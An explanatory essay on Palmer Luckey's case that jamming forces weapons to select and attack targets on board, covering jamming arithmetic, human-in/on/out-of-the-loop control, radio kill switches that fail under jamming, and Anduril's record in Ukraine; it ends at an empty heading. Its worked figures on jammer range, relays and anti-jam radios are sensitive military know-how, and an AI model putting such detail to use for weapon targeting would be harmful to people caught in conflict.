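# Palmer Luckey on jamming and why he says weapons must decide on board

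## How jamming cuts a drone off from its operator

Palmer Luckey is an American entrepreneur who sold his virtual-reality company, Oculus, to Facebook for $2 billion in 2014 and co-founded the weapons company Anduril Industries in 2017. He argues that an enemy can defeat any weapon steered over a radio link by cutting the link, so weapons must be able to finish their missions without an operator. When the Hoover Institution (2026) interviewed him in May 2026, Anduril had about 7,000 employees and, by the interviewer's figure, was worth around $60 billion. It makes attack drones, robot submarines and an unmanned fighter jet. According to CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*, it also makes a jamming system meant to knock out swarms of drones.

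Jamming is part of electronic warfare, the use of radio energy to block, deceive or locate an enemy's electronic equipment, and the defence against such use. Jamming drowns a radio signal in stronger noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver takes for a real one. The harm either does to a drone depends on which of its signals the attacker targets.

### Commands, video and satellite navigation

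Most drones in the war in Ukraine have a pilot. Michael Kofman, a Carnegie Endowment military analyst who does field work there, describes the common small attack type, the first-person-view drone, in the Hoover Institution podcast episode *Autonomy Now*. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and flies the explosive into the target, normally at ranges of about 15 km. Each drone relies on a control link, the radio connection that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and its video back. Many drones also use navigation satellites to determine their position.

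The operator's commands are the obvious target. In civil drones they usually travel at 2.4 or 5.8 gigahertz, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026), and even a jammer of moderate power can break the connection. The aircraft then hovers, flies home or lands, depending on its autopilot settings. Those responses make sense for a camera drone but are useless for a weapon on its way to a tank. Spoofing the command link takes more skill, because the attacker has to forge messages in a format the drone accepts, but it can give the attacker control of the aircraft.

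Video travels from the drone to the operator, so its receiver is with the operator. If a jammer drowns out the signal there, the drone still responds to the controls but the pilot can no longer see where to steer. Often the commands fail first. Because jamming works on receivers, many drones can still send data when they can no longer receive any, as Bronk and Watling point out in *Mass Precision Strike*. The pilot may then see a clear picture from a drone that has stopped responding. Watling and Sylvia (2025), in *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, also outline a deception attack that makes an enemy camera repeatedly send the same five seconds of recording, so that the command post sees no change.

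Satellite navigation signals are the weakest of the three. A receiver works out its position by comparing timed signals from several satellites, which are so faint when they reach the ground that a modest transmitter nearby can drown them out. The transmitter can also send stronger imitations with a false position and time, causing the receiver to calculate a wrong location. A pilot with good video can still navigate by looking at the ground. A drone that has also lost its commands may not be able to fly home automatically, because that normally depends on satellite positions.

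Jamming can also defeat a weapon that has no control link. Watling and Sylvia report that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell that nobody steers in flight, hit its target 70% of the time when it first reached Ukraine and 6% of the time by August 2023. They attribute the drop to Russian electronic warfare. Removing the operator eliminates one weakness, but the weapon still has to determine its position.

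### How close the jammer has to be

Whether jamming succeeds depends on how strong the noise is compared with the signal at the receiver. *Objective 3.10*, a reading from an engineering course, compares it to two people talking at the same volume, one of them right beside the listener's ear. In open space radio power thins out with the square of the distance, which gives a short formula:

jamming-to-signal ratio = (jammer power ÷ operator power) × (operator distance ÷ jammer distance)²

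Both distances are measured to the drone. The formula assumes that the signals travel through free space, with no ground or hills in the way, and that the jammer and the operator use equal antennas and the same frequency.

Suppose an operator sends commands with 1 watt to a drone 5 km away, and a 10-watt jammer is beside the target, 500 m ahead of the drone. The jammer has ten times the power and is ten times closer. Since received power falls with the square of distance, the jamming signal at the drone is 10 × 10², or 1,000, times stronger than the operator's. Engineers write this ratio as 30 decibels, because each factor of ten adds 10 decibels.

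The ratio climbs steeply as the drone flies in. With operator, drone and jammer on one line, 5.5 km from end to end, the figures are:

| Distance to jammer | Distance to operator | Jamming-to-signal ratio | Flight time to jammer at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 km | 1.3 km | 1 (0 dB) | 150 seconds |
| 2 km | 3.5 km | 31 (15 dB) | 72 seconds |
| 1 km | 4.5 km | 203 (23 dB) | 36 seconds |
| 500 m | 5 km | 1,000 (30 dB) | 18 seconds |
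| 100 m | 5.4 km | 29,000 (45 dB) | 4 seconds |

A radio that needs its signal to be at least as strong as the noise loses contact 4.2 km short of the target, when the drone is barely a quarter of the way there. Against the same jammer, a radio that can tolerate 30 decibels of jamming keeps contact until the last 500 m, which the drone covers in about 18 seconds. A truck doing 30 km/h moves 150 m in that time, so a drone that can only hold its last heading would miss it.

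Spread-spectrum radios can work against noise a thousand times stronger than their signal by using far more of the radio band than the message needs. Some hop between frequencies in a sequence that only the sender and receiver share. The US military's SINCGARS radio does so more than 100 times a second, according to *Objective 3.10*. Others use a code to spread each bit of the message across a wide band, and the receiver uses the same code to recover it. Spreading a signal over a thousand times its natural width gains about 30 decibels in the ideal case, less the margin the receiver needs to read the message. Steering commands contain little data, so there is room to spread them, but live video contains much more and is harder to protect this way.

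The video can outlast the commands because the operator's receiver is farther from the jammer than the drone is. In the example, the receiver is 5.5 km from the jammer. If the drone transmits video at 1 watt, the jamming at the receiver is only about 8 times as strong as the video signal, while the jamming at the drone is 1,000 times as strong as the command signal.

Either side can change these numbers. A 100-watt jammer would push the 30-decibel line out from 500 m to about 1.3 km, or 48 seconds of flight. The operator can respond by sending up a second drone as a relay. A 1-watt relay 1 km from the attacking drone would cut the ratio at 500 m from 1,000 to 40, because the commands would travel a much shorter distance. Bronk and Watling describe such relays, as well as receivers that accept commands from only one direction, but add that these measures need costly radios and skilled people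 to set them up. Satellite links are hard to jam, but their delay generally makes them unsuitable for steering an aircraft directly. Jammers improve too, and Bronk and Watling report that some specialist sets can track a hopping pattern and tailor their noise to it.

The free-space assumption probably understates the jammer's advantage. Near the ground, radio waves reflected from the earth interfere with those that travel directly, and *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) uses a model in which power falls with the fourth power of distance. Applied to both paths in the example, that rule would give a ratio of 100,000, or 50 decibels. This is too high for a drone at altitude with a clear view back to its operator, but it becomes more realistic as the drone dives at its target, where trees may also block the command signal while the jammer remains in plain view. Real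 jamming zones are irregular, and 500 m is only an illustration, but the link is still most vulnerable near whatever the jammer protects, which is where an attacking drone needs to go.

### What the drone can take over

Matthew Corbett writes in a collection from the Modern War Institute at West Point that in all but a few drone systems, a human operator handles navigation, flight control, the camera and payload, and the final run to the target. A drone has onboard autonomy when it can carry out such a function with its own sensors and computer, without a control link. The argument about weapons requires distinguishing between navigation, following a target that a person has picked, and selecting a target.

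Navigation is the least contentious. A drone can track its own movement from a known starting point with gyroscopes, a clock and instruments for airspeed and height. Errors build up as it flies, so it needs an occasional outside check. One method matches the camera's view against a stored map of rivers, roads and woods. Another takes bearings from the stars. Ground-following methods struggle with snow and low cloud, and star sightings need a clear night. Bronk and Watling judge that these techniques tend to bring a munition over a target but not precisely enough to hit it. The extra sensors also add cost, which matters for a weapon that armies use up in large numbers.

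Terminal guidance covers the last stretch of the flight. The operator marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and software then keeps the drone pointed at it. In the worked example, it has to do this for only 18 seconds. A person has chosen the target and approved the attack, but the software must keep tracking that same vehicle, which is hard if it passes behind smoke and two similar ones come out. If the tracker then locks onto one of them, the software has partly chosen the target.

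Target selection is the choice of which particular object or person to attack. When software makes that choice, a person may have set the type of target and the search area before launch, but nobody has looked at the specific target and decided to attack it. Anduril's Altius drone, which Luckey said has "a brain on it," can work this way. Michigan Public's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* reports that users can program it before takeoff to search for Russian tanks or other targets and strike them without a pilot.

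In the legal debate, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that only navigates by itself, or that homes on a vehicle its operator has marked, falls outside this definition because its software does not select the target. Luckey tends not to distinguish these capabilities. Schumpeter (2025), in *Palmer Luckey and Anduril want to shake up armsmaking*, gives Luckey's first lesson from Ukraine as the importance of drones that can "navigate and strike autonomously" under heavy jamming. Autonomous navigation raises few legal questions, but "strike" may mean either terminal guidance or target selection, which face quite different objections.

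A drone can also recognise a target without attacking it. Corbett imagines a reconnaissance drone that loses its link, flies on to areas its unit chose beforehand, and searches its video for items on a list of enemy equipment. When the software finds one, the drone works out the coordinates and flies back towards its operator until the link returns and it can report. The software identifies the object without help, but people still decide whether to fire. Because the report is delayed, the target may have moved by then.

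### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's part in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack beforehand. With a human on the loop, the software can attack on its own, but a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon attacks without a person approving or supervising it.

These arrangements depend on the radio in different ways. Approval needs a working link only at the moment the operator gives it, which can be before the drone enters the jammed zone. Terminal guidance can therefore keep a human in the loop even though contact fails before impact, but the operator cannot call the drone off if a civilian car pulls up beside the target during the last 18 seconds. Supervision needs the link for as long as the drone might attack, because the operator must be able to see and intervene throughout. Once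 jamming blocks the commands, the human on the loop can no longer stop a drone that has permission to go on attacking.

Luckey told CBS News that all of Anduril's weapons have a "kill switch" that lets a human operator intervene. If the switch works by radio, it stops working wherever jamming blocks the control link.

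## Luckey's argument from 2022 to 2026

At a recruiting talk in Sydney, apparently in 2022, Luckey argued for autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that future wars might involve billions of robots, too many for people to pilot individually. In *Virtual reality, autonomous weapons and the future of war*, Scott-Stevenson also reports that Luckey promised that evening that Anduril would always keep a human in the loop, and that its software would make no life-or-death decision without "a person who's directly responsible for that happening."

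The war in Ukraine gave him a second reason. In Schumpeter's column, which The Economist first published in June 2024, he said so many drones failed under jamming because they had no infrared or optical sensors to replace satellite navigation, and too little computing power on board to run current object-recognition software. His second lesson was that manufacturers must update their software constantly. If Russia introduced a new jammer, Anduril could use data from the front to work out a countermeasure and install it remotely. Such an update helps a weapon resist a particular jammer, whereas onboard autonomy makes losing the link matter less. Luckey wants both. The column also reports complaints from Ukrainians that updates came slowly and that jamming defeated Anduril's Altius drones. Luckey's third lesson was that weapons must be cheap enough to build in vast quantities.

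In July 2024 Luckey told NPR that drones needing no guidance after launch are also very hard to detect. They fly without a pilot's transmitter, whose signal the enemy could trace.

By April 2025 he was giving the two reasons together. In his TED talk *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, Luckey (2025) imagined a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States runs out of precision weapons in eight days. Afterwards the host asked about calls to ban killer robots. Luckey replied that people who propose remote control instead overlook the scale of such a war, which rules out one operator per machine, and forget that an enemy need only "break the remote part and everything falls apart." A month later he told CBS News that he was aiming for one person to command 100 aircraft.

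Luckey makes this argument most fully in SpyCast's *Palmer Luckey on the Next Generation of Intelligence* (2026), a podcast interview from April 2026. He said an enemy might not bother with jamming and could instead blow up the building where operators control the weapons, or send people to cut the fibre-optic lines to a satellite ground station in Nevada. He objects to weapons that rely on a continuous, high-quality radio link, not to links as such. *Anduril's Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles* (Terrill, 2026) reports an interview from that autumn in which he wanted every sensor to be able to feed every weapon, which would take a great many links. The two positions are consistent if a weapon uses the network when it can and keeps working when it can't.

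Luckey discussed communication links again in November 2026, at The New York Times' DealBook Summit. In *Palmer Luckey says nobody in the West actually wants Ukraine to win*, Stanciuc (2026) reports him saying that Washington would not let Ukraine use Starshield, the Pentagon's military satellite network, for fear that Russia would destroy it. Luckey said this to defend Elon Musk's caution over the civilian Starlink network, not to argue for autonomy. If he is right about Washington's fears, though, an ally can lose a satellite link without any attack, because the owner won't risk the satellites.

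### The argument in steps

Put in order, the case against relying on remote control has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An enemy can stop a weapon that needs its operator throughout the flight by breaking any part of the connection: the radio signal, the control site, the cables or the satellites.
2. In a major war, a capable enemy will break that connection often enough to affect the result.
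3. Software on the weapon can carry out the rest of the mission reliably enough to be worth using.
4. Losing because the weapons stopped working would be worse than the mistakes the software would make.
5. Therefore weapons should be able to finish their missions without an operator.

The first premise covers both jamming and strikes on control sites, which threaten different weapons. A jammer beside a tank affects the drones that come near it. A bomb on a control site could cut off every aircraft flown from there at once. That is a serious danger for large drones controlled by satellite from a few bases, but a much smaller one for first-person-view drones in Ukraine, whose pilots work in small teams along the front. The second premise is a factual claim that can be checked against evidence from the war in Ukraine.

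Luckey defended the third in his May 2026 interview with the Hoover Institution. The interviewer quoted Henry Kissinger's warning that nobody can predict what will happen when AI fighter planes meet. Luckey answered that Kissinger was probably thinking of chatbots. He said engineers can build weapon software that responds the same way every time and can formally verify it, which means proving mathematically that it meets a written specification. He said he would bet his life on such software never confusing a destroyer with a fishing boat, because the two differ so much in heat, outline, electronic emissions and wake.

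However, a consistent program can still be inaccurate, because it can make the same mistake every time. A destroyer at sea is also among the easiest targets to recognise. A tank under a net beside a farm shed, with its engine off, is far harder for a camera to recognise, and nobody can write a complete specification of what one looks like. Luckey's example supports the premise for some targets but doesn't settle whether it holds for the ones that matter most in a land war.

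The fourth premise is moral. At TED, Luckey called it "an abdication of responsibility" to refuse technology that could lead to better results, and he saw no moral high ground in a force that an enemy could beat by jamming it. This is persuasive when the alternative is the fall of Taiwan. If jamming would make an army miss some shots but not lose the war, mistakes by autonomous weapons matter more, and whether to use the weapons depends on how many mistakes they make.

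Luckey's conclusion also goes further than his argument supports. On SpyCast he spoke of weapons that can "continue to prosecute their targets" under jamming, which suggests that somebody has already chosen the targets. Terminal guidance would be enough for that, but Altius can also search for targets itself. Justifying that capability requires another premise, that links will often fail before anyone can pick a target. This may well be true of a drone hunting missile launchers far behind the front. It was false in the earlier worked example of the jam-resistant radio, where contact lasted until 18 seconds before impact.

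### Numbers, deterrence and hacking

Unlike the five-step argument, Luckey's argument from numbers would still apply if nobody could jam the radio link. Suppose one person commands 100 aircraft and each finds a possible target every ten minutes. A request for approval would arrive every six seconds. The operator could approve targets in groups, but would then no longer be judging each one.

Luckey also cites the shortage of people as a reason for automation. He told the Hoover Institution that the US Navy needs about a thousand ships or more, and could crew them only by automating most of the jobs on board. This reason has little to do with choosing targets, because software that steers a ship or runs its engines reduces the crew needed whether or not it is allowed to fire.

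The deterrence argument is that an enemy has less reason to attack a link if doing so won't stop the weapons. On SpyCast, Luckey asked why anyone would sabotage fibre lines in Nevada if the weapons already on a mission would complete it and the network would be back within hours. A cut cable might take hours to repair, but a destroyed control centre could take much longer, and the next wave of weapons may need it. Cutting the link would still stop commanders from redirecting weapons or learning what they had hit. The argument works better against expensive or risky sabotage than against jamming at the front, where troops will keep running jammers as long as some of the drones attacking them are remotely piloted.

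His point about hacking also starts from the radio link, which gives an attacker a way into the weapon. Luckey said he could launch an AI-controlled fighter jet with no radios, and nobody could then reprogram it without reaching it in the sky and plugging in a cable. Removing the radios does prevent remote takeover in flight, but it doesn't protect the software before launch, and the frequent updates Luckey recommends give an attacker repeated chances to tamper with it. He acknowledged a version of this risk when he said an employee might hide code that made anyone holding a certain printed pattern invisible to Anduril's security cameras. He said the company guards against such insiders and judged autonomy safer on balance. A good decoy could also still deceive the weapon's cameras, even if the weapon has no radio.

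### Mines, missiles and ship defences

Luckey argues that it is too late to keep militaries from adopting autonomous weapons. His examples at TED included anti-ship mines, missiles that home on the radars of air-defence batteries, the Aegis air-defence system on US destroyers, and the close-in guns that protect most US warships from missiles and drones. All of these can attack without a person choosing the particular target, so they are good evidence that militaries have already allowed it.

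Anti-radiation missiles and ship defences are weaker evidence for a drone that searches a wide area for tanks. An anti-radiation missile follows radar transmissions, which come from a limited range of objects, and a close-in gun fires at things flying fast towards the ship. Neither has to tell a tank from a tractor, or a soldier from a farmer. Supervising a ship's defences also needs no radio link that could be jammed, because the crew is on board and can switch them off by hand. Aegis shows that navies accept software that picks targets under supervision, but it is not a precedent for a weapon that its operators cannot contact.

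Mines and anti-radiation missiles come closer on that point, because a person generally cannot call them back. The missile flies only briefly and has a distinctive target, but a simple mine has neither limit and attacks whatever sets it off. Luckey uses the mine's inability to tell targets apart to argue for better software. He told CBS News that there is "no moral high ground" in a land mine that can't tell a school bus full of children from Russian armour, and that the real choice is between smart weapons and dumb ones.

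Luckey has a strong case if the alternative to a weapon that decides on board is an ordinary mine. But a drone can also be controlled remotely by a person watching through its camera. Luckey sets that option aside because of jamming and the shortage of operators, so the comparison with mines adds nothing to the case against remote control.

### What a kill switch can do without a radio

Luckey has changed the emphasis of his promises about human control since Sydney. In 2022 he spoke of a human in the loop. In 2024 Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told NPR that the aim was to make human decision-makers "more effective and more accountable to their decisions." At TED in 2025, Luckey criticised the rule that a robot should never pull the trigger, and proposed asking case by case whether people were taking responsibility for the use of force. In May 2025 he cited the kill switch as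 a safeguard. CBS News' *Anduril CEO unveils the Fury unmanned fighter jet* says it lets people intervene in an emergency or if the weapon does something unwanted.

None of these statements withdraws the promise made in Sydney. But a commander can be responsible for an attack without having approved its particular target, and a switch that stops a weapon is not the same as permission to fire. Because approval and supervision need the link at different times, jamming affects each promise differently:

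| Promise | When it needs the link | If jamming cuts the link |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Until the person gives approval | Holds only for targets the person had already approved |
| A person is responsible for each attack | When giving the weapon its orders | Holds, though that person may not know what the weapon is attacking |
| A person can stop the weapon | Until impact | Fails, unless the weapon can stop itself |
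| One person commands 100 aircraft | Whenever the orders change | The aircraft continue on their last orders |

The jet with no radios is the extreme case because it has no radio kill switch either. Once it is in the air, the only way to stop it is to shoot it down. Luckey was making a point about hacking, not announcing a product, but Anduril already makes something similar for use at sea. He told CBS News that its Dive XL submarine could carry out a mission lasting months without anyone communicating with it. A kill switch would be little help in an emergency if nobody could reach the submarine during that time, though the tasks Luckey gave as examples were following, hiding and running away, not attacking.

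Anduril could program its weapons to break off an attack when they lose contact. This would protect bystanders, but an enemy could then stop an attack by jamming the weapons, which is the weakness Luckey wants to remove. If the weapons continue the attack instead, jamming no longer stops them, but the operator can't stop them either. Anduril faces this choice with any kill switch that depends on the link, and Luckey's general promise of a switch on every weapon leaves it open.

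Limits set before launch are a partial solution. A weapon can shut down after a fixed time, stay inside a boundary on the map, or attack only certain kinds of equipment. None of these limits requires a link, but a boundary works only if the weapon knows its own position, and spoofing can mislead it. Preset limits also cannot respond to unforeseen emergencies in which an operator would want the switch, such as a ceasefire an hour after launch or refugees on the road.

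### Control by elected government

Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, reports that Luckey took the government's side in an early 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Luckey said decisions about use should stay "in the hands of the people," and that a company that goes beyond the law in choosing its military customers is moving towards a "corporatocracy."

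He developed the point on SpyCast. Officers answer to civilian leaders, voters can remove those leaders, and courts-martial can punish people who break the law. If a supplier adds its own conditions and can turn off its software when the military breaches them, its chief executive can ground aircraft and disarm ships. Luckey said no American president has had such a switch. The interviewer replied that the Pentagon could stop using Anthropic, and that the label put the company on a par with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm. Luckey disagreed strongly, but he left her objection to the label largely unanswered, saying instead that a company with such principles should not work with the military in the first place.

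This is consistent with Anduril's own kill switch, provided the military holds it. In both cases he worries that an outsider could stop the armed forces, whether an enemy by jamming or an executive by using a contract. He can also be relaxed about losing contact with a weapon because the controls he trusts most are laws, orders and punishment, which work before launch and after the attack, when jamming makes no difference. However, those controls don't protect people from a weapon that has already picked the wrong target.

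They also leave the manufacturer with more influence than Luckey suggests. Somebody has to decide how confident the software must be before it attacks, what counts as a tank, and what the weapon does when the link fails. If the Pentagon does not specify these settings, Anduril's engineers will set policy on the use of force. Luckey said at DealBook that he was "a dog on a chain" and needed to stay that way, but he was discussing who may buy American weapons, and government control is easier to see in an export decision than in code.

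### What Luckey stands to gain

Luckey has a financial interest in this argument, because Anduril sells both autonomous weapons, for which jamming is a main selling point, and a jammer, Pulsar. He told the Hoover Institution that the company had put $900 million of its own money into developing and building Fury, its unmanned fighter jet. In the same interview he acknowledged the conflict, saying "Don't trust me" and advising listeners to ask the military units that are working out how to use the weapons. Anyone can check that jamming cuts links, but his interest is a reason to want independent evidence for the third premise, that the software is good enough.

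Luckey also formally advises the government that buys the weapons. Demarest (2026) reported in *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* that Luckey appeared with Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich at the Marine Corps base in Quantico on 30 September 2026. The three lead Project Meridian, a 120-day Pentagon study of future war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it would identify "capabilities we must master," according to Terrill.

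Three watchdog groups have sued over Project Meridian. Terrill (2026), in *Lawsuit says Pentagon's future warfare panel lacks transparency and balance*, reports that they argue defence-industry executives should not shape the Pentagon's priorities. The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026) names the groups as CREW, Public Citizen and POGO, and says they claim the project is an advisory committee working in secret, without the charter or balanced membership that federal law requires. The Defense Department replies that MITRE, the non-profit research corporation running the study, applies safeguards against conflicts of interest. If the study recommends more autonomous weapons, Anduril will be among the companies best placed to sell them.

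## What the war in Ukraine has shown since 2022

Luckey claims that jamming defeats remotely piloted weapons and that weapons can overcome it only by making decisions on board. Both claims can be checked against the war.

In May 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the best-known estimate of Ukraine's drone losses, about 10,000 a month. RUSI also found at least one major Russian electronic-warfare system for every 10 km of front, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*. RUSI did not break the losses down by cause or by drone model, though people often cite the 10,000 as a measure of jamming. UAS Vision reports that the number came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers. That August a Ukrainian official, Yuri Shchyhol, put losses at 40 to 45 a day, or about 1,300 a month. He was counting only reconnaissance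 drones, which may explain part of the gap. Business Insider's *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023) left open whether RUSI had overstated the losses or Ukraine was playing them down.

Hit rates are more useful, though they also combine the effects of jamming with other causes of failure. Front-line operators told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that most cheap first-person-view drones succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives four causes for the failures: jamming, pilot error, hills and buildings that block the signal, and moving targets. Skilled pilots face Russian jammers too, so much of their advantage probably comes from skill. The sharpest drop that researchers have tied to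 jamming is still that of the Excalibur shell, which has no operator. Its hit rate fell from 70% to 6%.

Jamming still does a lot of damage. CSIS describes portable jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 m, and much larger sets that cover wide areas. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses the last 300 m in 11 seconds. Ukraine's jammers also interfere with its own drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded its unmanned forces.

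Even so, Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, and almost all of them needed a pilot. An army would not buy that many of a weapon that jamming reliably stopped. At a hit rate of 10 to 15%, an army needs seven to ten drones for each hit. It can afford that if each drone costs a few hundred dollars, but not if each costs a hundred thousand.

### Ghost and Altius

Early in the war, Anduril sent about 40 Ghosts, reconnaissance drones that look like miniature helicopters. Four people told Reuters that the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare and frustrated soldiers. A person with direct knowledge said the company had misjudged how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, replied in Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* that "everyone was having problems" with jamming.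 She said an updated model, Ghost X, reached the front in December 2023 and proved that the company had dealt with those problems.

James Acuna, a former CIA officer who advises on drones from Estonia, told The Kyiv Independent in late 2024 (*‘Battle-tested in Ukraine’*) that Ghost was an "abject failure" and that Ghost X was fine until it started failing too. He gave no figures. The newspaper also asked five Ukrainian drone pilots and builders about Anduril, and none had seen one of its products at the front. This is weak evidence about their quality, because Anduril had sent so few. Ukraine's front-line units received about a million drones in 2024, and 96% of them were Ukrainian-made.

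Anduril sent Ukraine about 100 Altius attack drones in 2023. Ukraine's security service stopped using them in 2024 because they kept losing communication and missing targets. Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front* cites The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) for this. Anduril says its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets, and Luckey put the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars. Ukraine's armed forces keep such information secret, so outsiders can't check either account.

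In March 2025 Britain's defence ministry announced a £30 million contract, with money from an international fund, to supply more Altius drones for use in the Black Sea. The ministry later told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy had "expressed their satisfaction". This is some evidence that the drones work, though it is the buyer's report of the user's opinion. Ships at sea are easy to recognise, so success there would not show that Altius had overcome its problems on land.

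In its fullest reply to critics, reported in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril conceded that Ghost and Altius both struggled early on, under jamming that left many drones with hit rates of 10 to 15%. That figure matches what Ukrainian pilots told CSIS, but it is for drones in general, not Altius specifically. Anduril says it then redesigned Ghost using Ukrainian feedback, and that Ghost X met new standards in Ukraine and in US government electronic-warfare tests. Reuters also reported crashes in Florida and Germany during 2025, but nobody has linked them to jamming.

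This record is evidence for Luckey's case. Ghost's troubles fit his explanation that drones failed in Ukraine because they could not operate without satellite navigation. Russian jamming was a serious threat if it could defeat the drones of a well-funded American company.

Anduril presents Altius as a drone that can find and strike targets without a pilot, so losing its connection should not make it miss. Ukrainian crews may have flown it by hand, the software may not have been ready in 2023, or false satellite signals may have misled it. The published accounts do not establish which explanation is correct. In each case, jamming could still defeat a drone described as autonomous. The failures therefore support Luckey's premise that a capable enemy will break the link, but count against his premise that the software is good enough, at least for the versions that Ukraine received.

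### Better radios, relays and cable

The first response to jamming was to change frequency. Skydio, another American drone maker, built its X2 to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when designers expected little jamming. The drone stayed on fixed frequencies, and Russian jammers cut its range and communications. According to CSIS, Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement, the X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate by camera up to 300 m above the ground.

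The V-BAT, a larger reconnaissance drone from the American company Shield AI, hops between frequencies and uses a more powerful link. In a 2024 trial it flew against seven jammers at once, and a company executive named Tseng told GovExec (2024) that it came within 1,000 m of them without being affected. Ukrainian forces then launched one from 40 km behind the front and flew it another 95 km into contested territory, where it located a battery of Buk air-defence missiles. It sent back the coordinates, and a rocket strike followed. This was partly a success for autonomy, because the aircraft had onboard software to work out its position without satellites. But the link also held, and people decided to fire. The drawback is the price, which The Kyiv Independent puts at $1 million each.

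Russia has improved the antennas on its Shaheds, long-range attack drones that fly to a set location by satellite navigation. An antenna with several elements can compare the signals reaching each one and cancel noise from a particular direction. In the ideal case, *n* elements cancel noise from *n* − 1 directions, so the defender needs at least *n* jammers spread around the drone. A member of Night Watch, a Ukrainian jamming team, gives the same rule in Trench Art's *A Proficient Chinese Spy Helped a Ukrainian Tech Team Jam Russian Drones*. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* that by November 2026 Ukraine needed roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded Shahed. The advantage may not last, since the defender can add jammers, but the better antennas make jamming more expensive without letting software choose any targets.

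Relay drones deal with the horizon as well as with noise. Over flat ground, a radio signal reaches roughly

distance in km = 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. An operator with a 5 m mast loses a drone flying 1 m above the ground at about 13 km. A relay at 200 m could reach the same drone from 62 km away. Hills and buildings shorten both distances. The relay also needs its own pilot and a link that survives jamming, and the enemy can shoot it down. CSIS found that relays were not always available or reliable.

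A satellite link works beyond the horizon, and Ukraine has used Starlink to steer explosive boats. But the owner can withhold the service, as Musk did in 2022 when he refused a request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

Russian units brought fibre-optic drones into wide use in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The drone unreels a glass cable as thin as fishing line, which carries commands out and sharp video back. Radio jamming cannot affect this link, and the drone gives off no radio signal for the enemy to trace. The pilot keeps control until impact, even when the drone is behind a building or down in a ditch, and can still call off the attack. Fibre-optic drones are therefore the clearest counterexample to the claim that weapons must decide on board to overcome jamming.

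The cable has drawbacks. Ordinary reels hold 10 to 20 km, and some hold considerably more. Each 10 km weighs about a kilogram with its reel, so the drone can carry less explosive. Trees and sharp turns can snap the cable, and troops can sometimes follow discarded strands back towards the launch site. Each drone also still needs a pilot for the whole flight, so cable does not address Luckey's argument from numbers.

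### Terminal guidance

CSIS describes how terminal guidance works in VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system. The pilot enters a code before the mission to activate the targeting function. If jamming interrupts the flight, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. The pilot then finds the target and locks the software on to it. If the link still works on the final approach, the pilot can adjust the aim towards a weaker part of the vehicle.

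The pilot must therefore see the target before reaching the jammer's zone. CSIS puts the typical recognition range at 1 km in combat, up from 300 m in earlier systems, and at 2 km in good conditions. A lock at 1 km leaves plenty of room against a portable jammer with a radius of 300 m, but a large jammer covering several kilometres may cut the link before the target is close enough to lock on to.

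CSIS reports that onboard navigation raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, and calls this three to four times more likely to succeed. Its own figures mostly imply a larger gain:

| Comparison | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gain in CSIS's ranges | 20% | 70% | 3.5 times |
| Middle of both ranges | 15% | 75% | 5 times |
| Largest gain in CSIS's ranges | 10% | 80% | 8 times |
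| Middle of the range for highly skilled pilots | 40% | 75% | 1.9 times |

The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and with companies, some of which sell the systems. CSIS says several interviewees agreed on them, but it gives neither the number of flights nor a common definition of a hit. Crews may also have saved the better drones for the clearer targets. There is good reason to expect a substantial gain, since the software removes the video delay, the dependence on the link and much of the skill needed, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from defeating jamming.

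CSIS also says that crews can use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This follows from the hit rates, so it adds little as evidence, but it shows why armies want the technology. Suppose a drone costs $500 and the guidance module $100. Each hit then costs about $4,200 with ordinary drones at a 12% hit rate, and $800 with guided drones at a 75% hit rate.

Adoption was slow at first. In November 2024 Ukraine was using dozens of such systems, but on a small share of its drones, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. CSIS counts 10,000 AI-enhanced drones bought that year, about 0.5% of all drones bought.

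### How far software chose targets by late 2026

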